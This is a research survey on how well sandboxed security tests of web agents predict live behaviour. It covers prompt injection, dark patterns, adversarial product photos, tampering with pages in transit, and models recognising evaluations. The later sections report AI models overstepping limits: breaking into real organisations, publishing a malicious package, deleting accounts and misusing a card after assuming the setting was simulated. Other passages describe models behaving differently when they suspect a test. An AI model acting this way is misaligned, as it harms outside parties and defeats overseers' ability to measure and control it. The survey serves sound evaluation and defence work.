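Testers could get closer to a live injection test without Amazon's help by altering the page in the agent's browser after it loads. The agent would then see the planted text among real adverts, reviews and menus. This method still would not test Amazon's own defences, because the text would never pass through them.

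### Copies of real pages

Several newer comparisons use copies of real pages, so researchers can plant attacks freely. In *When Bots Take the Bait*, Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026) studied pages that mislead an agent by persuasion, such as a form with a fake official notice asking for an identity number. These attacks succeeded 67.5% of the time on simple pages the researchers had built, on average across five harnesses all running GPT-4o.

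The researchers then copied pages from 26 real websites onto their own machines and added a pop-up that appeared near the end of the agent's task. The attack's success rate fell by 12.4%. Agents went to the wrong site or clicked the wrong element, and one harness often crashed when a page contained a pound sign or Chinese characters. In runs where the agent either completed the attack or refused, the attack still succeeded more than 70% of the time, about as often as on the simple pages.

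This fits part of Chiang and colleagues' results. In both studies, the attack success rate fell on more complicated pages because agents became clumsier, not more cautious. For its real-page test, *When Bots Take the Bait* also used the attack types that had scored highest on the simple pages, and this selection may explain a little of the drop.

A dark pattern is a page design that steers people into something they didn't intend, such as buying a paid extra that is already ticked. In *DECEPTICON*, Cuvin, Zhu and Yang (2025) tested six agents on 600 generated tasks with dark patterns and on 100 tasks using stored copies of real websites. Every agent fell for the patterns somewhat less often on the copied sites, but the average rate dropped by less than five percentage points, from 71% to 66%.

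GPT-4o had the highest rate on both sets, and Browser Use, running OpenAI's o3, had the lowest by a wide margin. The order in between changed, with GPT-5 moving from fourth most vulnerable to second. But the five worst agents on the real pages were all between 66.8% and 71.4%, with standard errors of about three points, so their order there is mostly noise. Mitchell's pattern from psychology seems to hold here, with large differences more likely to carry over than small ones.

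The two sets also contained different mixes of dark patterns. Designs that slip in an unwanted cost or product made up 45% of the real tasks and 15% of the generated ones. Reweighting the generated results to match the real mix reduces the average error from 4.7 points to 3.2, but worsens the prediction for GPT-5.

These are the most encouraging results for sandboxed tests of web agents, but they cover attacks that are relatively easy to simulate. Most dark patterns work within a page or two and don't depend on a stolen password being valid. A stored copy also keeps the real page's layout and text but not the site's live defences or other users, so the agreement shows only that generated pages can substitute for real page content.

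### A simulator that predicted progress better than performance

Hashmi, Ranjan and colleagues (2026), in *AdvSim2Real*, trained a web agent to resist prompt injection inside a "web world model", a language model that predicts what page will appear after each click. They did not test the agent's resistance outside the simulator. They checked only whether its ability to do tasks without an attack carried over to a real browser, which showed the same invented pages rather than real websites.

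Before training, the agent completed 75% of 150 form-filling tasks in the simulator but 26% in the browser. One reason is that the browser rejected badly formed commands that the simulator had accepted. Scoring was also stricter in the browser, where a program checked every field of the submitted form. In the simulator, a language model judged the runs and could accept a wrong answer. Fewer than a third of the simulated runs that the judge passed were also solved in the browser.

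Although the simulator greatly overstated the agent's ability, it correctly showed that the agent improved after three rounds of training on ordinary tasks. The agent's score rose by 4.4 percentage points in the simulator and 18.9 in the browser, so the simulator greatly understated the improvement. The four versions of the agent ranked in nearly the same order in both settings, except that the versions from the first and second rounds of training swapped places.

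The researchers then trained the agent further, against simulated attacks. After both stages of training, it completed 31% of tasks while under attack by an outside model, Kimi-K3, compared with 23% for the untrained agent. They did not test it against Kimi-K3 between the two stages, so the gain can't be attributed to either stage alone. It is also unknown whether the agent would show the same gain in a real browser. The world model doesn't always display the attack as requested. With Kimi-K3 as the attacker, the planted text appeared in 72% to 81% of runs, because the world model softens or drops requests that look implausible for the page. On a real page, text that an attacker manages to post normally appears as written.

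The ability results can't fill this gap, because an agent may learn to write valid commands, which helps in any browser, without learning to ignore planted instructions outside the simulator. The measure of security would also need to change. Hashmi and colleagues count how many tasks the agent still completes under attack, but the untrained agent failed about three quarters of its browser tasks even without an attack. An attack that aims only to make it fail would have had few successful runs to disrupt.

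## What changes when one feature of the test environment is varied

The simulated and live systems in these comparisons differed in many ways at once, so a gap between their results rarely has one clear cause. Other researchers have kept the agent and the attacker's goal the same and changed one feature of a sandbox. Some of the largest effects came from changing where the agent started, how well the attacker's goal fitted the user's task, and whether anyone answered when the agent asked for approval. There is much less evidence that realistic-looking pages make a test more accurate.

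### Starting on the malicious page

In *RedTeamCUA*, Liao, Jones and colleagues (2025) connected copies of a forum, a chat service and a file-sharing site to a virtual Linux desktop. In a typical case, the user asks the agent to install software by following advice on the forum, where an attacker's comment tells the agent to delete a system file first. In most tests, a script opened the page with the planted text before the agent took over. The researchers also ran 50 of the attacks from the start of the task, so the agent had to find the page itself.

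Attacks on Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded 100% of the time when it started on the page containing the attack and 50% of the time when it had to navigate there. For OpenAI's Operator, the rate fell from 46% to 10%, or from 94% to 42% if it received permission whenever it asked. The true effect of the starting point is probably smaller, because Liao and colleagues had picked the 50 attacks that worked best when agents started on the page, and some of those would have done worse in any second test.

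Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays the Price?*, found a smaller difference on WebArena's copy of an online shop. A planted review told the agent, Browser Use, to buy the attacker's product. The attack succeeded 70.8% of the time when the agent began on the shop's home page and 97.2% when it began at the review. From the records of the runs, the researchers think the rate rose because the agent could no longer fail before reaching the review, not because it had become more gullible.

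A test that starts on the malicious page overstates how often today's agents complete an attack during a whole task, because some would get lost before reaching that page. It better predicts the behaviour of an agent that never gets lost. A sandbox with unusually simple menus has a milder form of the same bias, because agents find the planted text more often than they would on a complicated site.

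Even an agent that reaches the page may have no reason to read the planted text. In one WASP task, the user asks the agent to comment "we are working on it" on a GitLab issue, which it can do without reading the issue. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (2026) describes a stricter version in which the right comment depends on whether the issue mentions data loss. That version also replaces WASP's conspicuous issue title, "A note from a gentleman thief". Because the task, the titles and the attack wording all change together, comparing the two versions cannot show how much each change matters.

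### Starting an attack and finishing it

Evtimov and colleagues found that WASP's attacks partly succeeded in up to 86% of cases, but that agents often failed to finish what the attacker wanted. They call this "security by incompetence". *ceLLMate* (2025) repeated the test and reports that fewer than 17% of attacks on OpenAI's o1 succeeded completely, and fewer than 7% on each of four other models, including GPT-4o.

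The number of steps in the attack explains part of this pattern. In Liao and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o tried to steal files in 88% of the forum attacks designed to make it do so, but it never succeeded, since it had to find a file, copy its contents and post them somewhere. When the goal was to delete or alter files, which can take a single command, it tried in 95% of cases and succeeded in 90%. A tester who counted only completed attacks would wrongly conclude that GPT-4o protects private files well.

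An attack on an agent that has to find the page itself must get through three stages:

attack success rate = share of runs that reach the planted text × share of those that follow it × share of those that finish

Liao and colleagues inspected each run of the 50 full tasks and recorded how it ended, so readers can calculate the three shares for several generations of Anthropic's models.

| Model | Reached the text | Followed it | Finished the attack | Attack success rate |
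|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 35 of 50 | 32 of 35 | 25 of 32 | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 39 of 50 | 30 of 39 | 24 of 30 | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44 of 46 | 39 of 44 | 38 of 39 | 83% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 50 of 50 | 25 of 50 | 25 of 25 | 50% |

Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4.5 followed the planted text about equally often once they reached it (91% and 89%). Opus 4.5 had a much higher overall attack success rate because it got lost less often and almost always finished. Its successor, Opus 4.6, never got lost, but it recognised the attack in half the runs. This brought its overall rate down to that of Sonnet 3.7, whose rate was low because it often got lost or didn't finish.

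The three shares also allow a rough forecast. An agent that was as easy to fool as Sonnet 3.7 but never got lost or failed to finish would have an attack success rate of 91%. Opus 4.5 came close to that. The forecast would have been badly wrong for Anthropic's next model, Opus 4.6, because it was better at spotting attacks, and the older results gave no way to predict that improvement.

More recent models often don't engage with an attack at all. *ANGLER* (2026) separately counts the attacks an agent engages with and those it completes. GPT-4o engaged with 89% of attacks that used distracting page elements and completed 39%. For each of four kinds of attack that come through the page, GPT-6.1 Sol engaged with at most 5.4% and Claude Sonnet 5.5 with at most 2.3%. Both models still fell for about a third of direct prompt injections, which don't come through the page, so clumsiness can't explain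 the low rates.

A low attack success rate on WASP is now weak evidence that a strong agent resists injections. In the tests for *Prismata* (2026), a defence against injections that cross from one site to another, the main set of attacks succeeded 85.5% of the time on average without the defence, but WASP's plainly worded attack succeeded once. When Syros and colleagues searched for attacks automatically, their success rates were also far higher than those of WASP's fixed wording.

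### The user who answers the agent

Operator asks for confirmation before important actions and stops for a human check when it suspects an injection, so testers must decide how the user would respond. Attacks succeeded in 7.6% of cases when Liao and colleagues assumed a user who stops every attack the agent asks about, and in 30.9% when they assumed a user who always gives permission.

Real users will fall somewhere in between. If they approved 70% of the attacks that Operator asked about, the rate at which Chrome users clicked past certificate warnings in Akhawe and Felt's study, the attack success rate would be about 24%:

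7.6% + 0.7 × (30.9% − 7.6%) ≈ 24%

This suggests that a test with a perfectly attentive user could understate the danger by a factor of three. The figure is only an illustration, because approving a payment is different from dismissing a browser warning.

An agent can also look secure when it is only waiting for an answer to a question. *Render Before Reading* (2026) reports that no attack on Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded in AgentDojo under the default instructions. The agent had often put off payments because the request left out details, so the researchers then told it that it had enough information and should not ask for clarification. In a sandbox where nobody replies, the attack ends when the agent asks a question, but a real user might tell it to go ahead.

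How much freedom the user gives the agent also affects how often attacks succeed. In Wang and colleagues' shop, the full request said that time was short and allowed the agent to buy with the account's saved details. The attack succeeded 77.8% of the time with this request, 66.0% without the permission to buy, and 61.1% without the time pressure. Liao and colleagues also found that more specific instructions can lower the rate. Tests that use only careful, narrow instructions will therefore make agents look safer than they are with hurried users.

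### How well the attack fits the task

Wang and colleagues also varied the attacker's aim while the user shopped for the same item. They tested two agents, Browser Use and NanoBrowser. NanoBrowser is a browser extension with separate parts for planning and navigation.

| What the planted review asks for | Browser Use | NanoBrowser |
|---|---|---|
| A product of the kind the user wants | 70.8% | 79.2% |
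| A different kind of product | 30.6% | 27.8% |
| Something other than a purchase | 5.6% | 27.8% |

Matching the attacker's goal to the user's task affects the attack success rate more than most changes to the page itself. A test's success rate therefore depends heavily on how its designers combined user tasks with attacker goals. AgentDojo combines them without matching them, so many of its attackers' goals have nothing to do with the user's request. This understates the danger from attackers who can guess why an agent is visiting a page, such as someone who posts a review of a kettle. Liao and colleagues matched every attack to the task, so their rates will be too high for users who visit the page for some other reason.

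An attack's success also depends on where the attacker writes. When Liao and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet the same kinds of orders to delete or alter files, the attack worked 48% of the time from a forum, 49% from a shared document and 73% from a chat message. They suggest that agents may trust a direct message more than a public comment. In tests on live accounts, Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban similarly found that attacks on OpenClaw succeeded most often through group chats.

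The star rating on a planted review changed the gap in attack success between two models. Wang and colleagues planted a bad review meant to make the agent cancel an order, and gave it either a low rating, which matched the text, or a high one, which contradicted it. The attack worked on GPT-5 in 55.6% of runs with the low rating and 19.4% with the high one, so GPT-5 seems to have detected the contradiction. It worked on Gemini 2.5 Flash in 86.1% of runs with either rating. Real attackers choose their own star rating, so a sandbox that gave every planted review five stars would make GPT-5 look much safer than it is.

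Which harness is safer can depend on the model. Across all attacks through the page, GPT-5 was safer in NanoBrowser (41.7%) than in Browser Use (53.0%), while Gemini 2.5 Flash was safer in Browser Use (53.9%) than in NanoBrowser (68.6%). A company that tested both harnesses with one of these models, chose the safer one and then switched to the other model would end up with the less safe harness.

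### What counts as a successful attack

Wang and colleagues grouped their 264 cases by victim (the user, a seller or the shop itself). They recorded separately whether the attacker succeeded and whether the user's task went wrong. Attacks aimed at users succeeded about half the time, and those aimed at sellers 57% to 60% of the time. The user's task went wrong in only 19% of runs when the user was the target, compared with 35% to 39% when the target was a seller. Checking only that the order went through would therefore miss most of the attacks on users.

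Some of this depends on how the researchers defined a completed task. In the attack that promotes another product, the user tells the agent to follow the advice in reviews, so if the agent buys the attacker's product, the attack counts as a success and the user's task counts as done. The user might be content, but the seller of the original product has lost a sale.

The exact threshold for counting an attack as successful can matter even more. In one attack, a false review warns that the shop drops single orders and tells agents to place three. The attack counts as successful only if the agent completes three separate orders, so two orders, or one order for three items, don't count. Browser Use with Gemini 2.5 Flash met this condition in 41.7% of runs, but the user's purchase went wrong in 88.9%. Some of the difference may come from agents' ordinary shopping errors, since they also fail without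 an attack. Still, a user who receives two unwanted items would probably consider the attack successful, even if they came in one order.

Strict definitions of success understate harm to victims and make rates from different sandboxes hard to compare. Rates also depend on how repeated runs are counted. Liao and colleagues count an attack as successful if any of three runs works. If each run had an independent 30% chance of success, this rule would give a rate of 66%. That may be the right figure for an attacker who meets the same agent three times, but it is too high for a single visit.

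### Clutter and page length

*BrowseSafe* (Zhang, Tenenholtz and colleagues, 2025) tested filters meant to catch planted instructions before the agent reads them. Most earlier tests used short pieces of text. *BrowseSafe* instead used 14,719 web pages modelled on what a browser agent with millions of users encounters. The pages included harmless items that resemble attacks and are common on ordinary sites, such as comments in the page code, text hidden for accessibility and invisible form fields that hold security tokens.

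On pages without harmless but confusing items, more than 20 models averaged 90.2% accuracy, measured with equal weight on catching attacks and letting harmless pages through. Adding three such items lowered the average to 81.2%, nearly doubling the error rate, and adding more made little further difference. A sandbox with clean pages will therefore make a filter look better than it is, but its designers may need to add only a few such items per page to correct most of the error.

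The wording and position of the attack also affected the filters' accuracy. They were right 84.9% of the time for blunt commands and 74.6% for instructions disguised as normal page content. They were better at finding attacks hidden in the page code than attacks written into visible text.

The researchers also trained their own filter, leaving one kind of variety out of the training data at a time. They scored it with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a filter catches more attacks and raises fewer false alarms. The usual score was 0.905. It rose slightly to 0.935 on websites the filter had never seen, but fell to 0.863 on new types of attack and to 0.788 when the attacks were in new places on the page. Hiding attacks in many places may therefore test a filter better than copying many websites.

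BrowseSafe did not vary page length separately, but its filter's design suggests that longer pages could cause more false alarms. The filter splits long pages into pieces and flags the page if any piece looks malicious. If a filter wrongly flags 1% of harmless pieces and its errors are independent, a harmless page with one piece has a 1% chance of a false alarm, and one with ten pieces has a chance of 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 10%. A developer who tested only short pages might have to make the filter less sensitive to use it on long ones, and it would then miss more attacks.

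These results are about filters, so they don't show whether clutter makes an agent more likely to obey a planted instruction. An agent might overlook the instruction on a crowded page, or get lost before reaching it, as happened with some of the copied pages in *When Bots Take the Bait*.

### Content that moves

On a shopping site, the products and adverts around an item change from one visit to the next. This variation matters most for attacks that use images. An attacker can alter the pixels of a product photo, in ways invisible to a person, to make the agent open a malicious address. The attacker computes these changes using a copy of the agent's model and screenshots of pages that contain the photo.

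*Environmental Injection Attacks against GUI Agents in Realistic Dynamic Environments* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested such photos on four open models and simulated versions of six real sites, including Amazon. The photo's position and surroundings changed from one screenshot to the next. Two earlier attack methods succeeded between 4% and 11% of the time on average. One ignored the photo's surroundings, and the other used 12 example pages per photo. The paper's new method, which was trained on many generated pages, succeeded between 17% and 50% of the time.

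Earlier papers had reported high success rates for the older methods on pages that stayed nearly the same. Zhang and colleagues did not rerun those methods on fixed pages, so we can't tell how much of the drop is due to movement. They did find that the attacker's preparation matters, because their own method's average success against one model, OS-Atlas, fell from 33% to 17% when they gave it only 100 screenshots to train on.

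An attack prepared and tested on the same fixed page will look more dangerous than it would be on a real site. But even if that attack fails on changing pages, the agent may still be vulnerable to an attacker who prepares for the changes.

The site's handling of uploaded images had an even larger effect. On the simulated version of RedNote, a Chinese social network, the new attack succeeded against the LLaVA model 61% of the time, but only 12% of the time when the researchers added slight random noise to the uploaded photos. Real platforms commonly resize and compress photos, which also changes the pixels. The researchers did not test compression, but a sandbox that shows the attacker's file exactly as uploaded may well overstate the danger.

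### Text and screenshots

Liao and colleagues report that giving agents an accessibility tree can lower the attack success rate but may also make them worse at the user's task. The agents may then seem safer partly because they are less able to carry out an attack. This loss of ability can be large. On *WebForge*, which contains no attacks, Gemini 3 Pro solved 75.9% of tasks with screenshots and page code, and 59.2% with the code alone.

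The type of input also determines which attacks can reach the model. An agent that reads the page code can find an instruction in a hidden comment, which a screenshot would not show, while an agent that reads only text cannot be misled by an image.

Wang and colleagues tried an attack of the second kind on Browser Use with GPT-5. They asked the agent to choose the best of three packs of Diet Pepsi, with 30 runs per condition. It chose the 15-pack in 10% of runs with the original product photo. When they added a false bestseller badge to the photo without changing any text, it chose that pack in 77% of runs. When they also gave the pack a low star rating, it chose it in 23%. They did not test the low rating with the original photo, so it is unclear how much the badge still influenced the choice in that case.

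A text-only sandbox would have missed this attack completely. If the agent in use receives screenshots, the agent in the test should too.

### Tampering between the site and the agent

Most sandboxed tests assume that the page arrives as the site sent it. Zhao and Cui (2026), in *Framework for Real-World OpenClaw Security Evaluation*, altered pages in transit. Their tool, ClawTrap, sits between OpenClaw and the internet and can replace a page, place a window over it or rewrite selected parts. In one demonstration, the user asked what was on the BBC's website and ClawTrap returned invented news. GPT-5-mini summarised the false headlines as genuine. GPT-5.4 responded that this was not the normal BBC home page, suggested that something might be rewriting the traffic, and proposed checking the BBC's news feed.

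In the other demonstration, the tool put a fake security warning on top of Google's real home page. Three stronger models identified the warning as suspicious, while GPT-5-nano mostly described the page. Zhao and Cui report no success rates, so the two examples aren't enough to rank the models.

A test that leaves out attacks that alter pages in transit understates the total danger, though perhaps not by much for most users. Browsers normally encrypt the connection to a site, so an attacker would first need some control over the agent's machine or a proxy it trusts. Testers could also alter pages in transit to plant text in real pages, instead of altering them in the agent's browser.

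### Pop-ups, consent dialogs and delays

WebForge argues that sandboxes like WebArena are too clean and therefore make agents look more robust than they are. It uses AI agents to build small websites, filled with product details, news text and images from real ones. One agent then adds pop-up adverts, cookie consent dialogs and simulated network delays. Another replays each task's solution in a browser and throws out tasks that don't work. Of 1,260 generated tasks, 934 remained.

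The sites sound more like the real web, but the researchers did not run the same tasks with and without the added disturbances. They did remove the agent that adds the disturbances and also repairs faults in the sites. Without it, the share of tasks that passed the check fell from 59.5% to 51.4%. This shows that the agent helps to produce working tasks, but it does not test whether the results predict behaviour on live sites.

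As evidence that its results carry over, WebForge cites another benchmark that ranked Gemini 3 Pro, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's GPT-5 models in the same order. Three competitors would finish in the same order by chance one time in six. Better models also tend to do better on most tests, so a sandbox without pop-ups might have produced the same order. WebForge acknowledges that it did not formally study the correlation.

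Success rates can differ widely even between tests on live websites, the setting WebForge imitates, because the tasks and the grading differ. The WebForge paper notes that Browser Use reported about 90% success on WebVoyager, a set of tasks on 15 live sites, but scored 30% on a broader set covering 136 live sites, with stricter human grading.

Harmless pop-ups might be worth adding to sandboxed security tests. If every pop-up in a sandbox is an attack, an agent that ignores all of them gets a perfect score, even though it could get stuck at the first cookie dialog on a real site. To find out whether harmless pop-ups also improve prediction, testers could build each site with and without them, run the same attacks on both versions, and check which results are closer to those on live sites.

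## What agents do when they take a setting for a test

An unrealistic sandbox can lead an agent to conclude it is being tested. If it then behaves differently, its score will be a poor guide to its behaviour on the live web. There is good evidence that models often recognise tests. The evidence that this changes their behaviour is more mixed, and very little of it concerns prompt injection.

### How often models recognise a test

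Researchers can ask a model whether it is being tested, count how often it mentions a test unprompted, or look for signs of test awareness in its internal activity. Joe Needham and colleagues asked models directly in an early study from 2025. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reports that leading models in that study could tell records of tests from records of real use with accuracy well above chance.

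The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a similar check on coding agents. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) built a simulated version of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in which a language model played the user and made up the tool results. They used it to run ordinary tasks based on the institute's own work, then showed each model a simulated session next to a real one. The best model picked out the simulated session 62% of the time, and most did worse than chance.

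The models did much better when the simulated task gave them an opportunity to sabotage research on AI safety, and they often explained that the situation was unusually sensitive. Souly and colleagues therefore distinguish between awareness that comes from the task and awareness that comes from the environment, such as fake-looking tool results. UK AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* describes later tests in which every model, including Claude Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, could reliably tell the institute's scenarios from real use when asked.

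An agent's suspicion that it is being tested is a bigger problem for security tests when it comes from the environment than when it comes from the attack. If a planted comment is so crude that the agent suspects a test, the same comment on a live forum would probably arouse the same suspicion, so the result should carry over to attackers who write that crudely. But if the agent is suspicious because the forum looks fake, the suspicion will disappear on the live web.

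Some models mention, unprompted, that they may be in a test much more often than others. In the sabotage scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 36% of cases when it could reason before answering, and a pre-release version of Opus 4.5 did so in 17%. Further training can also raise the rate. The talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes one OpenAI training run in which it rose from 2% early on to 20.6% late in the run.

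Such counts miss awareness that the model doesn't put into words. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found an internal signal that distinguished test prompts from real ones in all six open models it examined. Anthropic looked for similar signs inside Claude Mythos Preview. According to hugobowne's summary in *Evaluation Awareness*, 6.5% of the model's turns showed clear signs of awareness without mentioning a test, and another 1.1% mentioned one.

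*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) compared six measures of evaluation awareness on open models and found that they were barely correlated. A model that rarely mentions tests may therefore still be good at recognising them.

### Cues that give a sandbox away

*Can agents whose sole duty is to keep humans alive be hijacked* (2026) tested attacks on agents that looked after the crew of a simulated habitat. In early runs, the agents worked out that they were in a simulation because the equipment readings were all zero (the plant had never run), the timestamps started from zero, the clock was frozen and the crew had placeholder names. One agent identified the simulator from its sensor names. After the researchers fixed these flaws, the agents stopped calling the habitat a simulation in their reports, though they may still have suspected it.

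Similar cues could reveal that a self-hosted website is a test. A local network address in place of a shop's usual domain is an obvious one. Others might be a user with no past orders or a forum where nobody has posted for a year. Messages from simulated people are usually written by a language model and can read that way.

Fixing such details may not be enough. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found that open models' awareness of being tested depended more on whether the task was plausible than on how realistic the scenario was. This fits AISI's results, in which agents took ordinary tasks as real but not sabotage tasks. Web agent tests have an advantage because upvoting a post or buying a kettle is a plausible request.

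### Does the belief change behaviour?

Models that say they are in a test often behave more safely. Bharadwaj describes work by the company Goodfire and UK AISI which found that newer open models mention tests more often, and that this inflates their measured safety. Anthropic withheld the full results of one set of tests on Claude Haiku 4.5 because the model had clearly recognised all three scenarios, which involved blackmail, attempted murder and framing someone for a crime (quoted in Willison, 2025).

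A correlation like this doesn't show that the belief causes the caution. An extreme scenario may make a model both more suspicious and more careful, even if its suspicion has no effect on what it does. To test whether the belief has an effect, researchers need to change it while keeping the scenario the same.

Zhuang and Aranguri (2026), in *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, found that the open model Qwen3-32B responded differently depending on the purpose its reasoning gave for a test. It complied with requests 24 to 46 percentage points more often when its reasoning said the user was testing its ability to follow instructions than when it said the user was testing its boundaries. The researchers then inserted sentences expressing one idea or the other into reasoning that had not mentioned a test. Ten of the 11 sentences they tried moved compliance in the expected direction.

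Other researchers change the model's internal activity directly, a method called steering. Abdelnabi and Salem (2025), in *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models*, found a pattern of activity that accompanied test awareness and added or subtracted it while the models answered harmful requests. Without steering, QwQ mentioned being tested in 23% of its answers, and steering could lower this to zero or raise it to 55%. The effects on safety varied in size and direction from model to model.

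Steering may also change more than the model's belief that it is being tested. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) points out that the pattern for test awareness can overlap with the one that makes a model refuse. Subtracting the test-awareness pattern could then reduce refusals directly, even if the model's belief about its surroundings had no effect on them. Inserted sentences avoid this problem, but the model may treat them as a hint about what to do.

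All these experiments concern harmful requests or other misconduct. None of them changed a web agent's belief about a site and then measured whether it followed planted text. Chiang and colleagues' agent refused more often on mock-up sites than on real ones, but it too was dealing with a malicious user.

### Real systems mistaken for a simulation

In 2026, several models made the opposite error and treated live systems as part of a test. On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had escaped an isolated test and entered Hugging Face's systems. Anthropic then searched 141,006 records of its own cybersecurity tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026), published on July 30, reported that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations. Anthropic found a fourth incident in August.

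All four incidents happened in exercises where the model had to break into a fictional company's machine and find a hidden piece of text. Claude was told in the prompts that it had no internet access, but a set-up error had left the connection open. The prompts did not specify which systems were off limits. The models also ran without the safeguards that block cyberattacks in Anthropic's products.

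Claude Mythos 5 found instructions telling the fictional company's staff to install a software package that didn't exist. It decided to publish a malicious package under that name on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. It first reasoned that this would be unacceptable on the real internet, but then convinced itself that the internet was simulated, partly because the date was 2026. Fifteen outside systems installed the package. One of them, a security company's scanner, leaked credentials that the model used to enter that security company's live database.

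An internal research model lost access to its target when the machine shut down automatically. It ran experiments to find out whether it was on the real internet, decided it was on a sealed copy, and broke into an unrelated organisation's system. It stopped after recognising the name of a real company.

In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with almost the same name as its fictional target. In the most aggressive run, it downloaded users' data and deleted an account. It recognised that the website was real but assumed that the company was part of the exercise.

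An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable. It tried to end the task, but another configuration error stopped the command from working. After further attempts to give up, it broke into an outside machine and read one person's private information. It treated the machine as part of the exercise but never described it as simulated.

In July, Anthropic considered the first three incidents closer to operational failures than to failures of the models' alignment. Its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) revised that view, concluding that the models had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that let them continue. When separate copies of Mythos 5 saw each tool result from the incident by itself, they judged 79% of the results to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly acknowledged evidence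 that the systems were real in only about 1% of its actions.

Anthropic also replayed parts of the first three incidents with altered evidence or reasoning.

| Model | What Anthropic added | What happened in the replays |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Signs that the internet was real | It acted outside its sandbox about 45% of the time, as it did without them |
| Mythos 5 | A plain statement that the host was on the public internet | It never used the original route to upload the package, but looked for a simulated one 22% of the time |
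| Research model | A thought that the setting was real | It stopped every time |
| Research model | A thought that the internet was simulated | It never stopped |
| Opus 4.7 | A record showing that the company was real | It accessed the site 67% of the time, compared with 69% without the record |
| Opus 4.7 | A notice forbidding access | It accessed the site 23% of the time |

The research model's belief clearly affected its behaviour. Signs of a real internet made Mythos 5 acknowledge that the target might be real in 88% of replays instead of 11%, but they didn't change what it did. Its talk of a simulation may have been partly an excuse to continue. For Opus 4.7, permission mattered far more than realism. A model can therefore identify a system as real and still treat it as part of a test.

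These replays started in the middle of a run, so some of the bad behaviour may have continued what came before. Anthropic found evidence of this. A reminder of which systems were in scope stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of replays when it came immediately before the next action, but in only 40% when it came three turns earlier. Security tests with short tasks could miss this effect and make such reminders look more reliable than they are.

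Other developers had similar incidents. CNN reported in August 2026 that a Meta model had hacked another company during testing, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate UK AISI test in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet. The testers had given it that access deliberately.

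None of the four Claude incidents involved prompt injection, and Anthropic thinks the model is unlikely to behave this way unless someone has told it to carry out a cyberattack. But the company found milder cases in training, mostly in tasks on mock websites and applications. In about 0.025% of training episodes, Mythos 5 justified a reckless or dishonest act by saying that the setting was simulated. In one case, it paid for a ticket with a colleague's credit card. Anthropic suspects that training in so many simulations may make models more likely to assume they are in one when they are unsure. A web agent that assumes this on a live site could be careless with a real user's card.

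### Which way the bias runs

An agent that suspects it is being tested may become more careful, which makes it look safer than it is, or less careful, because nothing seems to be at stake. It may also take more risks if it thinks the testers want to see whether it can finish the task.

An agent that takes a setting for a test may behave well or badly. *OpenAI-HuggingFace* (2026) recreated parts of the Hugging Face incident and describes a run in which the model GLM 5.2 decided that it was in an artificial test of its abilities. This led it to try solutions outside the limits of its task, although the researchers don't think test awareness was the main reason for the behaviour they saw. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that, judging by its internal activity, an early version of the model sometimes seemed to recognise a test, never mentioned it and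 behaved well. In other cases, it seemed to recognise a test of whether it would refuse, and complied anyway.

If belief is the only difference between the two settings, the resulting error in an attack success rate is:

sandbox rate − live rate = (s − l) × (t − r)

Here s is the share of sandbox runs that the agent takes for a test, and l is the same share for live runs. The attack success rate is t in runs the agent takes for a test and r in runs it takes for real.

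Suppose an agent takes 40% of sandbox runs and 5% of live runs for tests. If attacks succeed 10% of the time when it suspects a test and 20% of the time when it doesn't, they succeed in 16% of sandbox runs and 19.5% of live runs. If those success rates are swapped, the figures are 14% and 10.5%. The sandbox result is therefore 3.5 percentage points too low in the first case and 3.5 points too high in the second.

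The formula also limits the error that test awareness can cause. If an agent takes only 10% of sandbox runs for tests, and never takes the live web for a test, the error can't exceed 10 percentage points. However, testers who rely on what the agent writes will underestimate s, because much of its test awareness doesn't appear in its writing.

Rankings can be less accurate when agents differ in how readily they suspect a test. The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* reports awareness scores of 60% for Kimi K2.6, 39% for GLM 5.1 and 17% for DeepSeek V4 Pro in one set of misconduct scenarios. If these models differed as much in a prompt injection test, and suspicion made them more careful, the sandbox would overstate Kimi K2.6's resistance the most.

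It is particularly hard to measure in a sandbox what an agent does when it wrongly treats a live system as simulated. Anthropic recreated the conditions of the incidents in a simulation, where Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs and its successor, Mythos 5.1, did so in 33%. In every harmful run, the model's output had described at least part of the setting as fake. This was correct, so the test can't show how often the model would wrongly reach the same conclusion on the real internet and act on it.

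### Replaying real use

Developers can remove many cues that a setting is a test by building tests from records of real use. OpenAI does this with a method it calls Deployment Simulation, in which a new model responds to past ChatGPT conversations. The company uses only conversations from users who allow this, and removes identifying information first. Its published results cover 20 kinds of unwanted behaviour, such as lying about the use of tools.

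Models seem less likely to take replayed conversations for a test. According to AI Productivity, GPT-5 predicted that it was in a test 10% of the time in standard evaluations and substantially less often in those based on real traffic. For GPT-5.1, the rate in standard evaluations was already down to 4%, so the method has less room to reduce it. OpenAI also acknowledges that the method can't detect every kind of misalignment, such as deliberate underperformance.

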